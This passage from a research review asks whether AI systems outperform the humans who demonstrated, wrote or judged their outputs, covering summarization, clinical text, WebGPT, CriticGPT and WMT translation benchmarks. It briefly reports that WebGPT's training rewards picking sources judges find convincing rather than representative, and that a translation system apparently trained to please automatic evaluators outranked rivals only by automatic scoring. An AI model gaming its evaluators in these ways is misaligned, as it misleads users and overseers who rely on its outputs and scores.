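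Part of the reason is probably that workers judged each piece separately. A worker who sees one section can tell whether its summary is accurate but not whether an event in it will matter 300 pages later. The Reddit judges could read the whole post in a minute or two, so they didn't have this problem.

### Clinical summaries by medical experts

Claims about medicine are more striking because the human writers are experts. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues reported in *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023; journal version 2024) that language models could outperform medical experts. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with human ones on three tasks: stating the main findings of a radiology report, shortening a patient's question, and listing a patient's problems from progress notes.

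In the pooled verdicts, physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of cases, preferred the human's in 19% and rated the two equal in 45%. Counting each tie as half a win gives GPT-4 a win rate of 58.5%. On radiology reports, five physicians each compared 100 pairs and never rated the human summary as more correct. Some human summaries confused left with right, and one listed a urinary tract infection that the physician judging it called a hallucination. In other cases, GPT-4 invented conditions, such as eosinophilia (a high count of one type of white blood cell).

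A hospital would want to avoid these serious errors whoever makes them. But the human summaries were references from existing collections, and the researchers didn't ask experts to write new ones under the conditions GPT-4 had. GPT-4's prompt included instructions, such as a 15-word limit for patient questions, and as many examples of the human summaries as would fit. The experts were its demonstrators in a limited sense, since it could copy what was useful in their work without retraining.

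Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, argue that the study's design and evaluation cast doubt on its claim about experts. They stress that a clinical summary must suit a particular reader and purpose, and Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider this context. A radiologist and an oncologist may need different facts from the same record, so a physician who is asked only which summary is more complete may not choose the one that is more useful in a clinic.

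There is even less evidence about safety. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such research, the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues covered 30 studies of medical summarization. Two tested their systems on data from outside institutions or populations, and one analyzed risks to patients. The studies reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, too wide a range to support any general statement about how often AI summaries of medical text are wrong.

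Small comparisons still find no clear winner. One from 2026, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, compared summaries of an expert consensus on rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. As with other claims of parity, it may have missed a real difference.

### Two hours per summary

People did much better in the most extensive recent comparison. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five models available that spring, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material was harder to summarize than Reddit posts or single news articles. It included Chinese novels, research papers to be explained to the public, groups of news articles, videos of scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

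Liu and colleagues selected 167 judges from 787 applicants by checking their ratings against those of subject experts. Three judges ranked each set of six summaries, without being told that one was human. The models' win rates against the human references ranged from 10% to 34%. The researchers also used the five models as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries, and the models favored the human references too.

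The human advantage was in content. Judges rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source, but rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent. These score differences are modest given how lopsided the win rates were.

People with an advantage over the models wrote many of these references. Editors wrote the synopses of the novels, and the summaries of the talks were the abstracts of the scientists' own papers. So the researchers also hired 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries. The workers had up to two hours for each summary and could consult reference works, but not AI. On every type of material, their summaries beat the models' in informativeness and faithfulness by slightly more than the original references did on the same documents, with an average lead of 0.32 to 0.51 points. With only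 24 new summaries of each type, the larger lead could be noise, but there is no sign that the human advantage depended on having editors and scientists as writers.

These workers had two hours, while the freelancers who only tied with a much older model had fifteen minutes. The extra time may explain the better result, but the material also differed, and that may matter more. On research papers, the AI judges rated human summaries more informative than the models' by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third. The models also wrote each summary in a single attempt in the main test. When they checked and revised their drafts, people still won 64% of comparisons on faithfulness, down from 68%.

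### Counting factual errors

Liu and colleagues also measured factual accuracy using four programs that split a summary into claims and look for evidence for each. When the programs could use both the source document and the web, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The web search may have favored the human references, since many were probably online already and a search could find the reference itself, or an article based on it, as evidence. Checking against the source document alone avoids this problem, and the human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher than the models' on four of the five types of material. On the fifth, explaining research papers to the public, the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74.

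Liu and colleagues attribute that reversal to background knowledge. Science writers often explain a finding using facts that aren't in the paper, and a check against the paper alone counts those facts as errors. This is a reason to read the earlier hallucination counts cautiously, since most of the human "errors" in them were additions. It doesn't prove that those additions were true, because they were checked only against the source.

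Readers may even want such additions. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers valued expert judgment that had no reference behind it on controversial topics, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a definite conclusion. A program that checked the summary only against its sources could count that warning as an error. The reviewers also noted slips they associated with human writers, such as "inhalation of 100%" with the word "oxygen" missing. They took a lack of mistakes as a sign that AI had written a summary, although they also noticed that the model's output wrongly described itself as a systematic review.

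## Did question-answering and chat models beat the people who trained them?

Most of the people who wrote summaries in the summarization studies had written them for other readers and other purposes. OpenAI's WebGPT is a clearer case of a model competing with its own demonstrators, because Nakano and colleagues gave the model and the demonstrators the same questions, nearly the same tools and similar standards for a good answer. People often cite tests of other assistants alongside it, but most of those tests compared the assistant with people other than its demonstrators, or with another model. These systems date from 2021 to 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the results are useful for understanding such comparisons but are weak evidence of what AI can do now.

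### WebGPT and its demonstrators

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. At each step it receives a text description of the current page and issues a command, such as to run a search, follow a link or quote a passage. It then writes an answer of about a paragraph, citing the passages it quoted. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

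A model trained only on ordinary text doesn't know these commands, so OpenAI hired 56 contractors to record demonstrations. It found them through the freelancing website Upwork and the data company Surge AI, gave them a paid trial and paid them by the hour. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. They produced about 6,000 demonstrations, which took around 15 minutes each, and 21,500 comparisons, which took around 10 minutes each. Five of the contractors supplied about half of the data.

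In the test, the two sides worked under similar conditions until it came to choosing an answer:

| | Demonstrator | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Graphical version | Text version with essentially the same information and actions |
| Memory of earlier steps | The person's own | A written summary |
| Answers per question | One | 64 |
| Selection | None | The answer that the reward model scored highest |

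The model achieved the 56% win rate mentioned earlier, but it was only about as factually accurate as the demonstrators, so its lead must have come mostly from other qualities. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the instructions for demonstrators and judges emphasized very similar criteria. But the reward model had also learned from about 16,000 earlier comparisons which answers judges following those instructions tend to choose, and it could use this to select among 64 candidates.

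A rough calculation suggests that the demonstrators would have won if each model had submitted a single answer, with no selection. On the reward scale, the best of 64 answers led a single answer from the cloned model by about 0.75 points, but led the demonstrators by only 0.24. If we can subtract one lead from the other, a single cloned answer would trail the demonstrators by about half a point and win 37% of the time. The same subtraction gives about 45% for a single answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Both figures are estimates, and preferences don't always add up this way.

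### Supported claims and true claims

Judges read each answer with the passages it cited. They could rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well the sources supported each claim, although most of these steps were optional 90% of the time. In the final verdict, judges were supposed to give the most weight to avoiding unsupported information, ahead of answering the question, adding helpful detail and writing coherently.

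Judges counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. They didn't have to find out whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues chose this rule because checking a claim against a quotation is much easier than researching it independently, and makes judges more consistent. Even so, two judges agreed only 73% of the time.

The rule's weakness is that a source can be wrong. The researchers published the answers to one randomly chosen question, which asked why we consider certain words "bad". The demonstrator wrote that a racist comparison dated back "hundreds of centuries", repeating a phrase from a dictionary website. Tens of thousands of years is plainly wrong, but the claim had a citation. WebGPT's answer was a smooth paraphrase of a single page from Vermont Public Radio. A judge who checked only the citations could have accepted both answers.

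Training can make this problem worse for the model than for people. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking sources that judges will find convincing, even if those sources don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

### Reddit answers and trick questions

WebGPT won 69% of comparisons against the top-voted Reddit answers. The best model in earlier research had won 23% against answers of this kind. For the WebGPT test, the researchers removed the model's citations and hired new judges, who received much shorter instructions and were supposed to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

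WebGPT's margin over Reddit answers was larger, but Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators. WebGPT's style differs from that of Reddit users, so judges could often have guessed which answer was which. Without citations, checking facts is difficult and may require expertise. The shorter instructions also make it harder to know what the judges were rewarding.

The Reddit writers had different aims, too. People use the forum to get an original, simple explanation, often because they don't want what a web search would give them. Many questions attract only a few low-effort replies. The top answer about "bad" words recommended a podcast without explaining why some words are taboo. The person who asked may have enjoyed the podcast, but almost any paragraph that addressed the question should beat that reply in a test.

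WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

So WebGPT could beat its demonstrators on questions like those it had trained on and still do worse than people on questions chosen to be misleading. Nakano and colleagues caution that it can make more mistakes than people on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and that its citations make its answers look more authoritative.

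### InstructGPT's opponent was another model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained. About 40 contractors both wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' outputs. In the best-known result, these contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 with over 100 times as many parameters. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against a GPT-3 model of the same size, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond.

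GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it was trained to continue text from the internet rather than to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT began a story about the frog. Most people who read French would also have understood the request, so beating GPT-3 is little evidence of how InstructGPT compares with people.

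InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a model that OpenAI had trained only to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. This is closer to a test against the contractors themselves, but a model can perform worse than the people it imitates, as the cloned summarization models did. OpenAI also adjusted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. An output with a positive score therefore scored higher than the average demonstration, but these scores only predict which outputs judges would prefer.

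### Hired writers and "softball questions"

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic compared its assistant with writers hired on Upwork who had good reviews and a record of successful work. The writers weren't demonstrators, since Anthropic trained its models on judges' preferences and skipped the stage of imitating human-written answers.

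After seeing some examples, the writers composed near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had two models write 17 replacements each. One model was trained to be helpful and harmless, and the other only to be helpful. A reward model ranked each model's replacements, and crowd workers then ranked the median one from each model alongside the writer's reply. The workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's reply 51% of the time.

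Taking the median avoids the advantage WebGPT got from submitting the best of 64 answers. It gives a reasonable picture of a typical reply, but discards the worst replies along with the best, so it can't show how often the model fails badly. The two win rates were also inconsistent with Anthropic's other rankings of the same models. The researchers think this is probably because the writers' prompts differed from the conversations crowd workers usually had. This is a reason to be careful with calculations that combine win rates from separate tests, like the one above for WebGPT.

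Since the writers composed both sides of each conversation, they also chose the questions. Bai and colleagues thought many of these were "softball questions" that a model could easily answer well. In one, the user wanted to know all about fracking, a way of extracting oil and gas. The writer admitted to not knowing exactly how it works, then gave two sentences about the harms. The model's reply described how fracking injects high-pressure water and chemicals into the ground, and gave arguments on both sides. The researchers thought the model's reply might simply be better, but noted that the question was common, vague and open-ended.

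The researchers believed they could have found many questions that people would answer better than the model. When they asked it whether five is greater than seven, it said yes. When they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a confused reply that ended by calling five the smaller number. A human writer would almost never make this mistake, but it wouldn't affect the model's win rate unless the test included a similar question.

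Subtle mistakes are a different problem because they can appear in the tested answers without affecting the result. The model's answer about the origin of "gaol", an old spelling of "jail", contained errors that most readers would need a reference book to find. Bai and colleagues conclude that people giving feedback don't penalize errors too subtle for them to notice. They hadn't expected their crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

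If similar judges assess answers in both training and the comparison with human writers, they can miss the same plausible-looking errors both times. The model could therefore win 56% of the time while making more of these errors than the writers did, or fewer.

### What Meta concluded from 180 examples

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a less formal comparison at Meta. They collected 27,540 demonstrations and trained a model to imitate them. To check the quality of this data, they compared the human answers with the model's on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive".

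This is a direct comparison between a cloned model and its demonstrators, before any RLHF. But "often competitive" is weaker than "better", and the researchers don't give a win rate or say who judged the answers or whether the judges knew which were human. Even if they had found an even split, 180 comparisons would have left a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The check was good enough for deciding how to spend money on data. Meta shifted its effort from demonstrations to preference comparisons, and eventually collected more than a million comparisons.

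Later in the paper, Touvron and colleagues go much further, suggesting that language models' "superior writing abilities", as shown by surpassing human annotators on certain tasks, come fundamentally from RLHF. They argue that a model trained to imitate annotators learns from their worst work as well as their best, and can't write better than the most skilled of them. But they add that people can recognize an answer better than any they could write, much as people who can't paint can criticize a painting.

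They cite two studies of ChatGPT as evidence that models surpass annotators. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had it sort tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. Its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of crowd workers, on average. This result is not evidence about writing ability, because the crowd workers were labeling text, while Meta's annotators were writing answers.

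The other study, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), is more relevant because it tested a writing task, though a narrow one. People evaluated short explanations of why a message was implicitly hateful, some written by ChatGPT and some by people. Neither study compared ChatGPT with an otherwise identical model that hadn't undergone RLHF, so neither can show that RLHF was responsible for its result.

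Imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to its demonstrators' skill either, since the chess models described earlier outplayed everyone in their training data by imitation alone. There is good evidence for the more modest part of Meta's argument, that judges can steer a model toward answers they like better than its imitations, as they did with WebGPT. Each task needs its own test of whether those answers are also better than what skilled people would write.

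### CriticGPT and paid code reviewers

The strongest results against contractors came from reviewing code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It learned from contractors' ratings of reviews, so the contractors served as judges rather than demonstrators.

For the comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote their own reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, and could run the code and consult manuals. Members of the same pool then judged the reviews without knowing who or what had written them, and never rated their own.

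When the code contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught, judges preferred CriticGPT's review to the human one 63% of the time. The researchers report a 69% interval, but the usual 95% interval would still run from roughly 58% to 67%. On bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, judges preferred the models' reviews more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may explain some of its larger lead there.

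This test had an advantage over WebGPT's because the judges received a description of a known bug and could check whether each review had found it. The models did better by this measure too, with both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without the special training catching many more inserted bugs than the contractors did.

The models' reviews were also longer, averaging about 310 tokens in the training data, compared with about 126 for the human reviews. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular software libraries and because the tasks were difficult. CriticGPT also had more chances to write a good review, since it used a reward model to search through 28 candidates for each piece of code.

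A review with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. The human reviews contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. A programmer with time to check every comment might still prefer the longer review, but one who trusts them all could waste hours or break working code. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, and their reviews had fewer invented bugs.

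McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, and describe the contractors only as typical of those who trained ChatGPT. In one task, contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. Reviews from an early version of the critic model didn't significantly improve their choices.

### Human demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

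These comparisons come from a period when companies bought thousands of human-written answers to begin training an assistant. According to Lambert's 2026 textbook, examples written by stronger models have since largely replaced the human-written ones. Meta's 180 examples help explain the change, because once a model's answers are about as good as the contractors', buying more of their answers to imitate costs a lot and improves the model only slightly.

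With this change, a new model may have no obvious group of demonstrators to be compared with, and developers' recent tests use other comparisons. In Cohere's 2025 evaluation of Command A, annotators compared it with other models, and OpenAI compared GPT‑5.2 with professionals in the occupations its test covered.

No major laboratory appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, a test of a new general-purpose assistant against its own demonstrators. Some may still run such tests privately, since a company considering buying more demonstrations would want to know whether its model can already write them.

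## Did machine translation reach or pass professional translators?

Machine translation has a fuller public record than chat assistants do. An annual competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), commissions human reference translations of its test texts, and in recent years judges have scored these alongside the machine translations. The tests show how a system compares with professional translators. The systems learn from huge existing collections of text, including parliamentary proceedings and UN documents, so the translators in the tests aren't their demonstrators.

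### Microsoft's claim of parity in 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had matched professional translators. They commissioned a new English translation of 2,001 Chinese sentences from WMT's 2017 news test because they doubted the quality of the existing one. Bilingual crowd workers scored each translation from 0 to 100. The workers saw single sentences in random order, so they couldn't tell how a sentence fitted into its article. The average scores of the machine and the professionals didn't differ significantly, which met one of the paper's definitions of human parity.

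Microsoft published its data, and two research groups used the same translations to check the claim.

### Sentences and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) replaced the crowd workers with professional translators who averaged 13.7 years of experience. These judges chose between the human and the machine translation without knowing which was which. Half of them saw the Chinese text and compared the translations for accuracy, and the other half saw only the translations and compared the quality of the English. Each judge saw some texts as isolated sentences and others as full articles.

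| What judges compared | What they saw | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy | Articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English | Sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English | Articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The professionals preferred the human translator's English whether they judged single sentences or whole articles. On accuracy, they showed no significant preference when judging single sentences but clearly favored the human translation when judging whole articles.

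Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, and some of its mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. In one six-sentence article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of those sentences has little reason to object to the name.

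### Why finding no difference is not parity

On single sentences, the human translation won 86 of the 189 accuracy votes that weren't ties, or 45.5%. The formula used earlier for win rates gives a margin of about seven points, so the 95% interval runs from 38% to 53%. The votes can't establish that the two translations were equally accurate, because they are compatible with anything from a slight human lead to the machine winning more than three times out of five.

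The test was also too small to detect a modest difference. If the human translation would win 55% of decided votes in the long run, a test with 189 votes would find a significant preference only about a quarter of the time. The votes came from only two judges. Läubli and colleagues discarded the other two judges' sentence votes after finding that some sentences came from articles those judges had also read.

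To demonstrate parity, researchers must decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter. If any win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equal, the whole 95% confidence interval has to fall inside that range, which takes at least 385 votes, not counting ties, even if they split evenly. More votes would still establish parity only in what the judges can see, and judges who see isolated sentences can't notice when a translation changes an app's name from one sentence to the next.

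When judges saw whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 decided votes, or 58%. That result is statistically significant and the sentence-level result isn't, but this alone doesn't prove that context changed the judges' preferences, because both could be noisy measurements of the same rate. Comparing the two directly gives a difference of 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 23. Context probably did matter here, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

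### Chinese text that began as English

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found a different problem in the test. Only half of the 2,001 sentences came from Chinese articles, and the rest came from English articles that WMT had translated into Chinese for its English-to-Chinese test. Microsoft's system and its hired translators were translating that half back into English.

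Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. The original Chinese in this test had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than the translated Chinese. Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations, then converted the rankings into ratings. On original Chinese, the human translation rated 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20. On Chinese translated from English, Microsoft's rated 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, a difference that could be due to chance.

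They found the same pattern in the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. On sentences originally written in Chinese, these workers had rated the human translation about five points higher than the machine's on a 100-point scale, and the lead was statistically significant when the researchers analyzed those sentences alone. The lead disappeared on the other half. So even amateur judges looking at single sentences had preferred the human translation of original Chinese, but averaging the two halves hid this.

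The translated half was also badly done, which may be part of the explanation. One sentence mentioned a book about the Los Angeles Central Library. WMT's Chinese version turned the library in the title into a museum, and both the human and the machine carried that mistake back into English. The human translator also wrote "Los Angles". Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had done the work, or that someone had lightly corrected a machine's output. Matching that translation is a much weaker achievement than matching a careful professional's.

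The judges' ratings also differed by expertise. On text originally written in Chinese, the two professionals rated the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, while the three researchers rated them 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often than the researchers did. With only five judges, some of this may reflect individual taste, but the pattern is consistent with the suspicion that people without translation training overlook subtle errors.

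### Two professional translations of the same news

If one set of human translations can be poor, a better-checked set should be a harder test for the machine. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) ordered a second translation, from a different company, of the articles originally written in Chinese. A native English speaker then checked it.

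The extra check seems to have made the new translation less accurate. Professional judges who read whole articles found Microsoft's commissioned translation more accurate than the new one by 64% to 27%, with no significant difference in the quality of the English. This gap between two professional translations is wider than the 52% to 37% gap between Microsoft's commissioned translation and the machine's.

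The second human translation was far ahead of the machine on the quality of its English but had only a small lead on accuracy, where judges preferred it 50% to 41% on whole articles and 47% to 35% on single sentences. Läubli and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy, although the sentence figures would be significant if every vote were independent. Showing judges the whole article didn't increase the human lead this time, so the effect of context on accuracy may depend on which human translation is compared with the machine.

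One of the researchers, who is bilingual, also looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them.

| | First human translation | Second human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Sentences with missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Sentences with a word-order error | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The checker had apparently cut content to make the text read better. One sentence in the second translation left out that the frequent meetings between executives of two companies were recent. Even the first translation, the best of the three, had errors in more than half of its sentences. "Professional quality" covers a wide range, and in 2018 the machine was near the bottom of it, below good professionals.

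### English to Czech, and counting errors

WMT's own judges found something similar in 2018, when they scored an English-to-Czech system by Martin Popel significantly higher than the human reference. The organizers warned against treating this as parity. The next year they used only texts originally written in the source language and let judges see the surrounding document. The human translation then beat the same system. According to Läubli and colleagues' 2020 paper, the human lead in WMT's standardized scores was 11 to 22% when judges scored isolated sentences and 39% when they scored whole documents.

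In *Transforming Machine Translation* (2020), Popel and colleagues tested their system on translating English news into Czech and gave the judges the context. The judges found that the system conveyed the meaning better than a professional agency did, but that the agency's Czech was more fluent. The objection about context therefore doesn't refute every early claim.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google sought a more exact measure than an overall score. They had professional translators mark every error in a translation and classify it as major or minor. The method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), usually deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, including where WMT's earlier crowd raters had not.

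Even professionals miss many errors on a first reading. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators a colleague's list of errors in translated news and asked them to correct it. The translators removed 21 to 25% of the listed errors and added new ones equal to 55 to 59% of the original number. Translators who reviewed their own lists added 30 to 41%.

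### The 2025 competition

By 2025 most of the systems at WMT were large language models, and the organizers had adopted many of the critics' recommendations. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used only texts originally written in the source language. They picked the hardest news, speech and social media texts with a program that predicts translation difficulty. Different sponsors arranged the reference translations for different language pairs, and professional agencies produced most of them. Judges worked through documents in order, marked minor and major errors, and gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, judges used MQM instead, where scores closer to zero are better.

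The table gives the results for the 15 language pairs that had a human reference. A range of ranks means the judges' scores couldn't separate the reference from the translations ranked near it. Each pair had around 19 competing translations.

| Translation | Judges | Human score | Best system's score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Bilingual crowd | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 |
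| English to Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 |
| English to Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | Translators or linguists | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | Professional translators | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | Professional translators | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 |
| English to Maasai | Bilingual crowd | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 |
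| English to Bhojpuri | Bilingual crowd | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 |
| English to Czech | University group | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | University group | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 |
| English to Ukrainian | Bilingual crowd | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 |
| English to Serbian | Bilingual crowd | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 |
| English to Russian | Bilingual crowd | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 |
| Czech to German | University group | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 |
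| English to Chinese | Translators or linguists | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 |

Human translations had the highest average score in six of the 15 pairs. In the other nine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, scored above them. Most of these nine differences were statistically significant, whereas the 2018 claim relied on the failure to find a significant difference. The machines' lead also doesn't depend on source texts that were themselves translations, or on isolated sentences. In the two Czech-source pairs, the human translators had an advantage because they worked from corrected transcripts of the speech recordings, while the systems had only the videos and error-filled automatic transcripts.

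A high rank doesn't always mean a usable translation. Gemini came first in Maasai, a language of Kenya, with 9.8 points out of 100. The systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai, and the judges gave even the human translation less than 10.

The objection about judges is harder to dismiss. The human reference came first or tied for first in five of the six language pairs judged by translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by others. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the languages and translation agencies also differed between the two groups, so the judges' training may not be the cause. In the sixth pair judged by translators or linguists, English to Chinese, ten systems finished ahead of the human reference.

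The judges' speed raises a similar doubt. For English to Ukrainian, they spent about 0.3 seconds per source word, or 200 words a minute. That is close to an ordinary speed for reading one text, but they were supposed to read both the source and the translation and mark the errors. The English-to-Japanese judges took about three times as long per word. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed didn't predict how well judges agreed, but judges who skim may agree because they miss the same things.

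### How much judges miss

Two studies from October 2026 measured how reliable such judgments are. For *Beyond Prompts*, a study from the technology company Yandex, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) collected new error marks from three professional linguists on each of 600 English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 competitions. On average, a linguist found 47% of the errors that another linguist had marked, while WMT's own annotators had found 12%. For serious errors, the figures were 65% and 27%.

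The less expert judges in Toral and colleagues' study saw a smaller human advantage than the professionals did, possibly because they overlooked errors more often in machine translations than in human ones. The human reference's low rank in Russian may therefore be partly due to who judged it. Popov and colleagues didn't test whether their linguists would have ranked it higher.

Kocmi and colleagues report a check of the Serbian results. A machine-translation researcher with experience of human translation re-marked 40 documents after noticing that the official judges had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. The official judges had marked errors in 19% of the words in the human translation. The researcher marked errors in 8%, compared with 6% for Gemini's translation. The human translation rose from sixth place in the official ranking to second among the nine translations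 rechecked, and the gap between it and Gemini's narrowed to half a point in overall score, with Gemini's still ahead.

AI evaluators can now match people at some parts of evaluating translations. Popov and colleagues' best evaluator, which combines three language models, found 60% of the errors a linguist had marked, and about as many of its marks were confirmed as a second linguist's. It agreed with the experts about which of two translations was better 69% of the time, compared with 75% for another expert, and it cost about a twentieth as much.

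Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, reported less encouraging results for both human and model judges. They compared four language models with human annotators on several collections, including one covering 70 language pairs. On WMT's 2023 data, agreement between people, and between models and people, was well below the usual threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions. The models were especially poor at finding minor errors, which matters most when comparing good translations because these may differ only in minor errors. The models worked from instructions alone, whereas Popov and colleagues had tuned their evaluator's instructions and examples, which may explain some of its better results.

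Developers can also train a translation system to score well with an AI evaluator. At the 2025 competition, automatic scoring ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human judges never ranked it first outright. Its developers had used similar automatic scores in training, which Kocmi and colleagues think may explain the difference. Training a chat assistant with a reward model carries the same risk.

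### Are human references still the best translations?

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles results from WMT, the annual machine translation competition, in which professionals marked translation errors using the MQM scheme. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs: the reference came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth. Between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

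The one exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the direction for which Microsoft had originally claimed parity. The human reference ranked 12th of 16 in that direction in 2023, five years after critics had shown that the claim was premature.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans because it sets one or two references against the best of at least 12 other translations, and the best of many entries has usually had some luck. Luck could explain the result for Japanese to Chinese, where the reference lost by only 0.13 penalty points per passage. It is a poor explanation for the German and Spanish results, where several systems finished ahead.

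But Kim and colleagues' data end in 2024, and the 2025 results don't continue the trend. In both 2025 language pairs scored with MQM, the human reference was in the top group. In one of them, Japanese to Chinese, it rose from second place to first against newer systems. The texts had also changed, and the result may depend as much on which translator an agency assigns as on how much the systems have improved. The systems tested in 2025 now have successors, so these ranks describe software from more than a year ago.

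Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's reference translations don't necessarily get the editing that a sworn legal translation or a published book would. This matters most for literature, where systems earned their highest scores. But the English literary test text was two chapters of an amateur story, and the organizers note that judges who look for errors may give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

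## Which players did game-playing systems beat, and under what conditions?

In a game, the score shows which side did better, so researchers don't have to rely on judges who may read too fast or favor a certain style. But a win means less if the human player was a beginner, had less time than the machine or had to use slower controls.

### The Atari games tester

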